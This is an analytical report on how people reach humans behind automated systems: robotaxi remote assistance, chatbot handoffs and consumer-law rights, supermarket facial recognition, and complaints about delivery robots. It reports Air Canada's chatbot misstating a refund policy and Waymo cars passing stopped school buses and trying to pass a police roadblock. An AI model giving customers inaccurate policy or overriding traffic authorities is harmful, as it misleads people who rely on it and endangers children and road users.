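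Hogan describes another signal that depends on shared understanding, the rolling road block, in which a California Highway Patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. He was confused when he first saw one, but he slowed down and stayed behind it. A Waymo car tried to get past one. California's motor vehicle department cited that incident when it banned Waymo from the state's freeways, days before the recalls.

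The supervision team can't easily catch these mistakes, because software that misreads a gesture with confidence won't request help, and an officer can't scan a QR code on the window of a moving car. The car could instead alert an agent whenever it detects someone directing traffic, and remain stopped until the agent confirms that the officer has waved it on. This would generate many requests at a busy intersection, and agents can misread signals too, but as with the Austin school bus, waiting by mistake would usually be safer than driving on by mistake.

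### Disability and language

Waymo's support is more accessible to its riders than to people outside the service. Riders who can't hear or speak can use chat or email. An agent can look through the car's cameras to guide a blind rider to the door, and can hold the car if someone needs more time to reach it. Riders who need a wheelchair-accessible vehicle can use the same app to book a conventional van with a human driver.

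Pedestrians with disabilities have no such arrangement, although they have more to lose when a machine is in the way. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, who felt that robots would make them compete for space on the sidewalk. The researchers also interviewed eight people who design or study robots, who said that companies often address accessibility only after something has gone wrong. Both groups wanted companies to consider it from the start. Four workshops then paired disabled people with robot developers to design something together.

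The interviews took place by video call and used pictures and footage of robots, so they are better evidence of what disabled people worry about than of how often robots obstruct them. The developers' admission is harder to dismiss because it reflects poorly on their own industry.

Waymo's app works in six languages besides English, and the car's screens and recorded announcements also work in Spanish and Chinese. The safety plan doesn't say which languages the agents speak. A rider could book a car in Polish and find after a crash that no agent understands Polish. Translated menus don't solve this, since people mostly call an agent about things the menus don't cover.

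### The cost of being watched

Remote staff need cameras to help people, but the cameras also let them watch people who don't want help. Waymo's stated uses for its in-cabin cameras include responding to emergencies, dealing with lost property, checking that riders follow the rules, and improving its products. According to The Next Web (2026), staff may review footage after a problem and watch a trip live in urgent cases. Waymo says it doesn't use facial recognition to identify riders.

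In the summer of 2026, Waymo disabled a car and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds inside were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from it (Neuman, 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*). The local police joked on Facebook that taking a Waymo had at least kept the teenagers from driving drunk. More than 150 people commented, and some were uneasy about a company handing its own passengers to the police.

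A taxi driver might also have called the police, but passengers can see a taxi driver and guess how much the driver notices. In a robotaxi, they can easily forget the cameras, and the company keeps the footage. Still, Kasendar said the experience made him more likely to use Waymo because it felt safer.

The sleeper calls show how privacy and safety can conflict. A sharper camera or a breathing sensor would reduce false alarms but would collect more intimate information about every rider. A reasonable compromise would be to open the live video only after a rider fails to answer or asks for help, tell the rider when it opens, and record who looked.

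Bystanders have less say than riders. Someone eating lunch in a square never agreed to the company's terms, whereas riders do so when they open an account.

### Should people know about the hidden worker?

In the autumn of 2022, two trash barrels on wheels drove around Astor Place, a busy plaza in New York, for ten hours. They looked autonomous, but two researchers at the edge of the seating area steered them with joysticks. Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) analysed 274 encounters on video and interviewed 65 people or groups for *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*.

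Many people wanted to know who was behind the robots. They looked around for an owner, asked strangers, and wondered whether it was a joke, an art project or a city scheme. Fourteen raised concerns about privacy, including where the footage went. One man kept asking passers-by who was doing this, got no answer, and pulled a robot over. Bu and colleagues assume he took it for a surveillance device, which is plausible, but they never interviewed him.

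The operators had to improvise much of their work. Their instructions were to avoid driving quickly at people, respond to requests and perhaps offer the barrel to someone finishing a burger. When one robot got stuck, the other bumped it free, and a girl watching asked if they were fighting. People also took a robot's wobble on uneven ground to mean "yes". Researchers have since begun studying how hidden operators manage robots in public, including in *The People Behind the Robots*, a 2025 study by Hannah Pelikan, Fanjun Bu and Wendy Ju that Porfirio and colleagues cite.

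*SSUP-HRI* (2024), which describes the Astor Place recordings, reports that the operators hid their controllers or wore sunglasses so that people wouldn't notice where they were looking. This made scientific sense because people behave differently once they know a person is steering. Concealment may also protect workers from someone angry enough to topple a robot. It can even make bystanders more helpful, since some people in the Sydney experiment looked for the person in charge and left without doing anything.

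A company running a service can't use the scientific reason for hiding its operators. Its workers deserve protection, but they can stay anonymous while the machine displays the company's name, a phone number that someone answers, and a notice that staff may be watching or listening. Some people will find the notice unsettling, but they would have more reason to be upset if they discovered the watching later. Neither field study compared hidden operators with openly acknowledged ones, so we don't know how much a notice would change people's behaviour.

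When a Waymo car plays a recorded message such as "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way", a remote worker may have chosen it, or the software may have played it automatically. A person in the street can't tell which, and so can't tell whether anyone would hear a reply. "A Waymo worker can see you and is moving this car" would be just as short, and people would know that someone was there.

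## How do chatbots and shop recognition systems hand people to staff?

A customer starts the conversation with a company's chatbot and may wonder whether a person will ever read it. A handoff moves the conversation to a member of staff. With facial recognition in a shop, the software starts the process by flagging a face, and staff decide whether to confront a shopper who never asked to talk to anyone. In both cases, employees can correct the automated judgement or reinforce it.

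### What should trigger a handoff

Companies can program a chatbot to hand over in several situations, each of which leaves some people out.

| Trigger | Whom it helps | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | Anyone who knows they need one | People who don't know they can ask |
| The software has low confidence in its answer | People with unusual or unclear questions | People who get a wrong answer the software is sure of |
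| The customer seems angry | People whose conversation is going badly | People who stay polite or give up |
| The subject has high stakes, such as fraud or a death | People who could lose a lot from a mistake | People whose serious problem starts as an ordinary question |
| The same problem keeps coming back | People whose earlier answers didn't work | People who leave after the first bad answer |

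The general rule of weighing the risk of a mistake against the delay of asking a human applies here too. But customers can say when the wait is worth it, so a request for staff should be enough by itself. The chatbot might reasonably offer once to finish a simple task, such as resending a receipt, but it should stop offering after a second request.

Anger alone is a poor trigger for handing a customer to staff, because customers who shout would get help before those who stay calm. Julie Geller of Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, told CX Dive that customers should always have a clear, easy path to a person, "especially when emotions or complexity come into play". It matters that the path is always available because software can miss both emotion and complexity.

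### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline charges less for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply linked to a page that said nobody could apply after the trip.

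Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied for a partial refund within a week. Months of emails followed, and in February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept. The case went to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which published its decision as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

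Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline never explained this argument, but Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The airline had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It also relied on the terms of its contract with passengers, but didn't give the tribunal a copy.

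Rivers held that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy. He found that the airline had failed in its duty to take reasonable care to be accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. He awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. He seems to have made two addition errors that cost Moffatt $20, because the individual fares and taxes he listed give damages of $670.88.

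Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so we can't tell whether it could hand customers to staff. A confidence threshold would have helped only if the chatbot's confidence score had fallen below it. A rule that sent every question about bereavement refunds to staff would have worked whatever the score.

### What the employee needs to see

On the day of the booking, an Air Canada representative told Moffatt by phone that each flight would cost about $380 at the bereavement rate. There was no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the trip. If the call came after the chat and the representative could see the chatbot's answer, the airline could have corrected it before Moffatt travelled.

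An employee who takes over from a chatbot needs the conversation, the customer's account details, the reason for the handoff and a record of what the chatbot has tried. Anything the chatbot promised should stand out in this information. Otherwise the employee may give the correct policy without realising that the customer has already spent money because the chatbot gave a wrong one.

A short summary saves reading time, but it can hide the mistake that matters. "Customer asked about bereavement fares; explained how to apply" would have been a fair summary of Moffatt's chat, yet no reader would have seen a problem in it. The employee should be able to open the full exchange next to the company's actual policy. The same risk is a reason to keep more than the chatbot's summary on record in case a customer later complains.

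Losing context is an old problem in call centres. The preamble to Spain's new customer-service law, *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025), describes customers who call repeatedly and get different, even contradictory, answers from staff who sometimes have no specific training. A chatbot adds another source of answers that may not match the others.

### How a company can hide the way out

A company can make it hard to reach a person without refusing outright. Its chatbot can answer every request for a person with another menu, recognise only certain phrases, or offer a transfer only after several failed answers. The company can also assign so few staff to these chats that customers give up waiting.

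The way a company measures its chatbot can encourage the company to hide the button for reaching staff. Imagine 1,000 chats, of which the chatbot solves 600, staff take over 250, and 150 end because the customer gives up. If the company counts every chat that ended without staff as a success, the chatbot's success rate is 75 percent. If the company then hides the button and 100 more customers give up instead of reaching staff, the rate rises to 85 percent, although the chatbot solves no more problems than before.

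The same preamble suggests that many of the complaints that reach Spain's consumer authorities would have gone to the companies instead if their customer service had worked better. When a customer gives up on a chatbot, a public office may therefore have to bear the cost of handling the complaint.

### Klarna brings people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became the best-known example of a company that used a chatbot for customer service and later reconsidered. In February 2024 it announced that its chatbot, built with OpenAI's technology, was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Fortune (2024) reports that conversations averaged two minutes, down from 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent. Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later told shareholders that it was doing the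 work of 700 employees.

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He now wanted customers to know that there would be "always a human if you want", according to Maginative's *Klarna Dials Back its AI Customer Service Strategy*. Klarna began testing an "Uber-type" arrangement in which remote workers would eventually replace its outsourced agents.

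Klarna's change was only a partial reversal, though Maginative calls it a significant one. Siemiatkowski gave up the idea that customers could do without people, but Klarna kept the chatbot and its plan for a much smaller workforce. It also kept its policy of not replacing employees who left, except for the freelance customer-service agents it was hiring. According to Finextra, the company described its strategy as "evolving".

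His admission is good evidence that Klarna had a problem, because it contradicted what he had been telling investors. But he gave no figures for the loss of quality, and the 2024 figures don't measure it. The chatbot's conversations could have been shorter than the old average because it took mostly easy questions, even if it answered them no better. Repeat inquiries fall when customers give up as well as when the company solves their problems at the first attempt.

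Klarna could have compared its chatbot with staff by randomly assigning similar customers to one or the other, then asking them a week later whether their problem was solved. It could have reported the results separately for simple questions and for disputes, because an average dominated by simple questions would barely change if the chatbot handled disputes badly.

### The right to reach a person

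Klarna chose to make its promise and can withdraw it. In the European Union, people buying financial services at a distance now have a legal right to something similar. Directive 2023/2673, as printed in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)204*, gives them "a right to request and to obtain human intervention" when the seller uses online tools. The European Parliament lists chatbots and robo-advice (automated financial advice) as examples of such tools.

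Member states had to write the directive into national law by 19 December 2025 and apply it from 19 June 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2023/2673*, 2023). In Ireland, for example, the new rules let consumers ask to speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot when they buy financial products online, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran (2026).

The right is strongest before the customer signs, when the seller already has an incentive to help. After the contract is signed, it applies only "in justified cases". A customer can insist on speaking to a person to understand a loan before taking it, but when disputing a charge later, may first have to argue, possibly with the chatbot, that the case justifies human help. The staff member must use the same language as the information the customer received before the contract.

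Spain's law covers many more ordinary businesses. It applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and transport, whatever their size. According to the legal publisher Tirant (2025), they may use AI but must provide a person whenever a customer asks for one. In finance and telecoms, existing industry rules take priority. The law came into force on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt. The law firm Monlex (2026) advises them to let customers switch from a chatbot or phone menu to a person at any point, including the start.

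The law also limits waiting times, but lawyers summarise the limit differently. Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026) describes an average wait of less than three minutes, while Monlex says 95 percent of calls must be answered within three minutes. A company could meet the first standard and miss the second. If nine callers in ten wait 30 seconds and the tenth waits 15 minutes, the average is just under two minutes, but only 90 percent of callers get through within three minutes.

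Clifford Chance adds that a company has answered a call when the caller can explain the reason for it and ask for personal attention. On that reading, a voice bot that picks up at once and records the reason might meet the three-minute limit even if the caller then waits much longer for a person. The separate right to speak to a person on request should prevent this if regulators also measure the wait for that person.

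Most other customers in the EU have no such right. Before the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, the legal blog Inside Privacy pointed out that a company could not make a chatbot its only contact channel, but that people could not demand a human in every kind of business. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the bill would forbid any trader from running an online interface in a way likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". A button for reaching a person that leads back to the chatbot would be an obvious target. If the button did lead to staff but there were too few of them, that would be harder to challenge under this wording. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal.

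These are rights for consumers, so they would be little help to a bystander whose path a delivery robot has blocked.

### A false match in Rotorua

Customers in supermarkets with facial recognition have the opposite problem, because staff approach people who would rather be left alone. On 2 April 2024, Te Ani Solomon was shopping with her 13-year-old son at a New World supermarket in Rotorua, New Zealand. Two staff members mistook her for another woman, came up to her and told her she had been trespassed, meaning the store had banned her.

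Solomon, who is Māori, showed identification, but she told 1News that it made no difference to people whose mind "was already made up based on what they saw" (Indian Weekender, *Foodstuffs Sorry After AI Misidentifies Maori buyer As Shoplifter*). The store called the incident a "genuine case of human error" and said it would apologise (Conchie, 2024, *Supermarket facial recognition trial*).

The store was one of 25 in a trial by Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket group, from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Cameras compared every shopper's face with a watchlist of people that store had recorded as offenders or their accomplices. If the software rated a match likely enough, it alerted staff, and two trained employees were supposed to check the match before anyone acted on it.

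The trial aimed to prevent serious harm such as assaults. Scarlatti, a firm Foodstuffs paid to evaluate it, estimated that serious harmful behaviour fell by about 16 percent, or about 100 incidents. RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that Scarlatti attributed about half the reduction to staff approaching people after an alert.

### Did staff correct the software?

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that shop cameras scanned 225,972,004 faces, counting many people more than once, and that the software raised 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches and did not confirm the other 534, or 31 percent.

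If all 534 were false matches, the software made one for roughly every 423,000 scans and was wrong in almost a third of the alerts it sent to staff. An employee looking at an alert needs to know the second figure. We can't be sure that staff rejected all 534, since some shoppers may have left before anyone could check. But many of these shoppers probably avoided an accusation because an employee looked at the pictures.

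Foodstuffs North Island and the consumer organisation Consumer NZ disagreed about how many people staff had wrongly approached. Foodstuffs first announced one misidentification and, separately, four cases in which it established the customer's identity "after we spoke to them". Consumer NZ argued that those four were mistakes too, which makes five. The count had reached nine by the time the Privacy Commissioner reported in June 2025, and staff had asked two of the nine to leave, according to RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025).

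Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes less certain figures from the full inquiry report. The checking process failed in up to 13 cases, in which staff either approached someone without the two checks or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 104, the store's notes were too poor to show whether the match was right, whether staff had approached anyone, or both. Sagen, who opposes the technology, counts all 117 as failures of the check, which goes too far because poor notes don't mean an innocent shopper was accused.

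Staff approached someone after about half the alerts, roughly 870 times. Nine mistakes would be about 1 percent of those approaches, and 117 would be about 13 percent. The true figure is probably near the lower end, but nobody can establish it from those notes.

### Why two people can make the same mistake

A second check helps most when the two employees judge independently. If each would accept a false match one time in ten, both would accept it one time in a hundred. But if the second employee mostly trusts the first, the rate stays close to one in ten, and the shopper faces two people who seem to have confirmed the match.

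The two people checking a match may also be relying on the same poor evidence. The inquiry found that Foodstuffs should have checked its watchlist for low-quality images before the trial began, and that its failure to do so was one of four factors behind a serious misidentification. A blurred photograph makes it easier for both people to mistakenly see a resemblance, especially when software has just flagged a match.

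So when their check failed, the staff gave the software's alert more authority. Without the alert, Solomon would probably have bought her groceries undisturbed. "Human error" is accurate, since employees were there to catch the mistake, but it leaves out that the alert brought her to their attention. Scarlatti itself judged that facial recognition most likely increases the chance of a false approach, simply because it leads staff to approach more people.

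### What the Privacy Commissioner decided

Michael Webster, the Privacy Commissioner, found on 4 June 2025 that the trial had complied with New Zealand's Privacy Act. Collecting images of every visitor's face was highly intrusive, but he judged that the safeguards had reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. These safeguards included the two-person check, a ban on adding children to the watchlist, and the deletion of almost all images within a minute. During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the score needed for an alert from 90 to 92.5 percent. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* describes this as one of several changes that followed two harmful misidentifications.

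Webster was less confident about bias because the software came from overseas and had not been trained on New Zealand's population. He could not rule out worse results for Māori and Pacific people, so he insisted on human checks before staff act on an alert. This is sensible, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner also lists human bias among the risks. If the software falsely matches Māori shoppers more often, and staff are also quicker to believe those matches, the checks would reduce total mistakes but leave Māori shoppers with a larger share of them. Solomon's case can't show whether this happened. Webster told Foodstuffs to monitor how skin tone affects both the accuracy of matches and the way stores respond.

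The evidence that the system prevents harm also has a weakness. The trial was meant to compare stores with and without facial recognition, but Sagen reports that the stores without it sent in less and less data, so the evaluators mainly compared results over time. Webster still accepted that the system had reduced serious violence. Solomon told RNZ (2024) that nine shoppers harmed for 100 incidents prevented was a high rate. Those nine know how the system harmed them, but no one can identify the shoppers and staff who avoided an assault because of it.

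Foodstuffs' separate South Island company followed with a three-store trial that began in October 2025, according to RNZ (2025). By December 2026 Woolworths, the other large supermarket group, was trying the technology in two Auckland stores. It cited a 360 percent rise over four years in incidents involving weapons, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026). People who object to the cameras may soon struggle to find a large supermarket without them.

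### What a misidentified shopper can do

The most useful time to correct a false match is while staff are still talking to the shopper, but they check the match before that conversation, so the check can't take account of anything the shopper says or shows them. Identification helps only if the store knows the name of the person on its watchlist. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) indicates that the watchlist includes a name only if the person volunteered it or the store obtained it some other way. Without a name to compare, a driving licence can't show that the shopper is a different person from the one on the watchlist.

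Staff could treat an alert as a reason to ask, not as proof. They could check the watchlist picture again with the shopper in front of them, and let the shopper carry on if any doubt remained. This would sometimes let a banned person buy groceries under observation. That is a real risk if the person has a record of violence, but for a suspected thief it is less harmful than throwing out an innocent customer.

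Foodstuffs now sets the alert score at 93 percent and trains staff to handle misidentifications. A misidentified shopper can choose to resolve the matter through a process based on tikanga, Māori customary practice. People can also ask whether they are on a store's watchlist and request removal by email. The request must give the date and time of the original incident, what happened and why the store should delete their details.

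That form suits someone who was involved in the incident. A lookalike knows nothing about it and may have no entry to remove, because the watchlist picture shows someone else. That picture could set off another alert on the lookalike's next visit. Foodstuffs reviews its watchlists every three months for entries that cause too many false matches, but a wrongly stopped shopper should be able to ask for that review at once.

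If the company doesn't resolve the matter, the shopper can complain to the Privacy Commissioner. Solomon told RNZ that she took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal partly because her son still didn't fully understand what had happened.

Shoppers may find it harder to get evidence than to find somewhere to complain. At midnight, the recognition system deletes the images that caused that day's alerts. Foodstuffs keeps a record of each alert for three years, but without the picture. This protects shoppers by limiting how much face data builds up, but someone who complains the next morning can no longer ask an outsider to compare the two images the software matched. The store's ordinary security cameras may still have footage. Foodstuffs could ask every misidentified shopper whether to keep the image until the complaint is over, but staff would have to ask before midnight.

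## How are complaints checked and decided?

Complaints about shop cameras, robots and cars go through much the same steps. Someone has to receive the complaint, identify the machine and save its records. Someone then has to judge who was at fault, decide on a remedy, reply, and change the machine if necessary. The operator usually controls everything the machine recorded, while the person complaining controls their own account and perhaps a phone video or a medical record.

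### Ten phone calls about one robot

One evening in spring 2026, Li Gordon-Washington was standing at a street corner in Philadelphia when a delivery robot weighing about 150 pounds bumped into her from behind. She kicked it by reflex, and says it drove toward her once or twice more. She had only a scratch, but thought someone should know. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* describes her attempts to report it, which took about ten calls and half a day.

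The robot was making deliveries for Uber, but an Uber support agent didn't seem to know there were robots in the city. Avride, which makes the robots, offered to notify its insurer, although she had told the company she wasn't making a claim. The state's consumer protection bureau sent her to the Philadelphia Parking Authority, which regulates Uber's cars but not the robots. A dispatcher on the city's 311 line suggested she file a police report to get the video, which she thought would waste police time.

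The right office was PennDOT, the state transport department, which accepts reports by email. Companies must also tell PennDOT about an incident within 24 hours, and Avride did. PennDOT said it was the first such incident officially reported in Pennsylvania. The official system worked, but only because Avride reported itself. Otherwise, PennDOT might never have heard from the woman, who had spent half a day looking for the right office.

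### Which robot, and where is the video?

To match a complaint to a machine, a company needs a time, a place and preferably the machine's name or number. Each Serve robot in Chicago has a name on it, which a pedestrian may remember more easily than a serial number. The company can then check which of its robots was there, but an outsider can't. If the company says it had no robot on that street, the complainant can do little to dispute this without a photograph.

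The next step is to save the recordings. Each Coco robot has five cameras that record constantly, according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*. Both Coco and Serve say they review "all evidence", including video, when someone reports a safety problem. But each company decides what to keep, possibly before it has decided whether the complaint matters. As with Foodstuffs' alert images, quick deletion can leave a complainant without evidence.

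### An injury in Chicago

A 33-year-old man in Chicago's Lincoln Park neighbourhood said he tripped over a Serve robot in autumn 2025 while trying to catch a bus, and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. Serve's representative said the man "simply walked away" with no visible marks. The company later processed a claim on his behalf, according to a Chicago Tribune report published by Government Technology as *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*.

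Both accounts could be true. People often walk away from injuries that turn out to need treatment, and a robot's camera may miss a cut. Video is good evidence of where the robot was and whether it moved, but a better record of the injury is the clinic's, which the injured man controls. Someone would need to see both to decide the case fairly. A stationary robot could still be at fault if it had stopped where a person hurrying for a bus could not reasonably be expected to see it.

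Anthony Jonas told CBS News that he turned a corner one morning, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on its flag. He also needed stitches, and was seeking legal action. He may be the man in the Tribune's report, so anyone counting injuries from news stories could easily count one accident twice.

Judging fault also requires an explanation of what the machine did. Avride said its robot in Philadelphia was "completing a turning maneuver that had already been initiated" when it made "minor contact". The company's statement doesn't explain why the robot failed to stop for a woman, or address her account of it coming at her again.

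### Remedies, replies and repairs

People who complain don't all want the same thing. Gordon-Washington wanted someone to record the problem and prevent it from happening to a child or an older person, and an insurance claim would have done neither. Jonas had medical treatment and was left with a scar, so money matters more in his case.

Damage to property can be simpler to settle when nobody disputes that a robot caused it. When the two robots crashed through Chicago bus shelters in March 2026, the city said the companies were responsible for the cost of repairs. The companies worked directly with JCDecaux, which maintains the shelters, and both shelters had new glass by mid-morning on Wednesday, a day after the second crash.

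The last step, changing the machine, is the hardest for a complainant to check. Avride told the Inquirer that it had taken measures to make similar contact less likely, but gave no details. After Coco's robots bunched up on a Chicago sidewalk in September 2026, the company said it had "solved the routing behavior" and added safeguards, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). That may well be true, but only Coco has the route records needed to check whether the error has come back.

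### Why Chicago's numbers disagree

Chicago allows delivery robots under a pilot programme that ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. Two city departments run the programme, and the permit requires companies to report injuries. For 2025, Coco and Serve reported a few safety incidents in nearly 30,000 miles of sidewalk travel. In December 2025, the city added a category for delivery robots to its 311 line, so residents could complain without going through the companies.

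Meanwhile, a resident named Josh Robertson had started a petition asking the city to pause the pilot until it released its findings on safety and disability access, held a public hearing and set clear rules. The form included a field for describing incidents. By 8 December 2025 the field had more than 350 entries, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, and by May 2026 more than 1,000.

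The petition's 1,000 entries include several months of 2026, while the companies' handful of reports and their mileage cover 2025, so the gap between the two counts is not good evidence that the companies are hiding almost everything. The December total matches the 2025 period more closely and would mean about one entry for every 86 miles.

Even if the lists covered the same months, they would count different things. The most common theme in the petition is obstruction, such as a robot stopping in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. A blocked sidewalk usually injures nobody, so the permit's injury rule wouldn't require a company to report it. The companies' list also includes harm to robots. City records show a Coco robot "recovered" from a canal in July and three Serve robots "flipped" in December.

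The petition's count has its own biases. Robertson began by handing out flyers in the Lakeview neighbourhood, and most complaints came from the North Side. Robots may cause the most trouble there, but people there were also the most likely to hear about the petition. People who fill in a campaign's form already tend to dislike the robots, and the published totals don't show how many entries describe the same event or how many anyone has checked. Alderman Bill Conway, whose ward was an early testing ground for the robots, told Axios that his office had received only "a handful of questions". His residents may have had few problems, or may not have thought to call him about the robots.

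Company reports have the opposite weakness, because they leave out any event that the robot didn't detect and the injured person didn't report. Suppose the handful was five reports in 30,000 miles, or one every 6,000 miles. If only one event in twenty led to a report, there were 100 events, or one every 300 miles. Nobody knows what share of events is reported, so the reported rate can't show that the robots are safe.

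Two incomplete lists can give a better estimate than either one alone. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The city could do the same with injuries, using

estimated total = (injuries on list A × injuries on list B) / injuries on both lists

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the companies list five injuries, the petition lists 20, and two appear on both. The petition includes two of the companies' five, or 40 percent. If it also includes 40 percent of all injuries, the total is 50. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an injury more likely to be on the other. That is probably false here, since someone with a serious injury is likely to report it to both, and the estimate would then be too low. Matching the entries also requires a date and place for each one.

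Having an outside auditor watch a random sample of the robots' own video would be a better way to count obstructions. The count would then include people who stepped into the road but never complained. The auditor would also see many people going about their business, so the sample should be small and the auditor should keep only the counts.

### What bus cameras changed in Austin

Austin's school district can detect violations without a complaint. All 519 of its buses have cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, School Transportation News reports. Under a city ordinance, each violation notice is mailed to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a Waymo car is Waymo. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district released 19 videos, recorded between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November 2025. In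 one November video, a car stops while a student crosses in front of it, then drives on before the student is out of the road, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

The videos gave the district a record that Waymo didn't control and let it apply the same test to every driver. The cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by human drivers. But these totals can't show whether human drivers or Waymo's cars are worse, because Waymo had only about 100 cars in the city in August 2025. A fair comparison would divide each group's violations by the number of times it encountered a stopped bus.

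On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, first heard about the problem from the news. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were very likely, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

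On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office followed up on the Austin district's letter to Waymo, which cited the 19 incidents. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused to suspend service at school times, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

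Waymo was already working on the problem when the regulator wrote. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company told NHTSA that its monitoring had found the first known case, also on 22 September, and its engineers had identified the cause in October. The software was designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After an August update, it sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a correction, and on 2 December to call it a recall. We can't tell whether it would have taken that last step without the district's videos and the regulator's questions.

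The two sides' counts also differed. Waymo's report linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, while the district counted 19 violations from mid-August onward. Waymo was counting only cases caused by the fault, and the update it blamed reached most cars only in mid-September. Any earlier violation probably had a different cause, which the recall might not have fixed.

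### Did the fix work?

Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The district replied that five more violations had followed. Waymo later said the correction reached its cars gradually between 5 and 17 November. The last of the district's first 19 videos is from 14 November, so the cars in those five violations may not have had the new software yet. The district had good reason to distrust the letter, but the five violations alone don't show that the correction failed.

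Later violations are better evidence. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said there were two or three more violations afterwards. By the middle of January the total number of violations was 24. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that investigators added an incident from 25 March to their inquiry.

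A short test can easily miss a rare fault. If a car wrongly passes one stopped bus in every 500, a test of 100 encounters has about an 82 percent chance (0.998^100) of showing no mistakes. The district's cameras cover many more encounters, all in real traffic.

The cameras recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November, and five in the roughly eight weeks after the correction was complete, a period that included the Christmas holidays. This looks like an improvement, but the violations didn't stop. The later ones were not necessarily caused by the same fault. On 12 January, the car sent a request for help and a remote agent mistakenly answered "No".

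NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into the recall, which covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, whereas most of those in Austin's public count happened before.

Both can be right if NHTSA is counting incidents that Austin's cameras didn't record, such as those in other cities or in Waymo's own records. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) explains that NHTSA's filing lists eight Austin citations but keeps Waymo's reports and the total confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car can also pass a bus illegally where nobody issues citations. The public knows that violations continued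 after the software fix, but not how many or how often Waymo's cars behave correctly.

### Austin's public incident list

Austin also publishes a dashboard of incidents involving driverless cars. City staff compile it from 311 requests and reports by other city departments, and update it on Mondays. The City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page warns that staff have not validated the reports and that the list may miss events. The list also leaves out anything people posted only on social media.

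A list like this can help find patterns, such as a junction where cars keep getting stuck, but it can't settle who was at fault in a particular case. Bray (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, told a city commission that Austin uses the data to give companies feedback, look for patterns and inform state and federal agencies. Texas doesn't let cities regulate automated vehicles, so Austin can collect complaints and ask for changes, but only the state can suspend a company's permission. Chicago has more leverage over sidewalk robots because it issues their permits.

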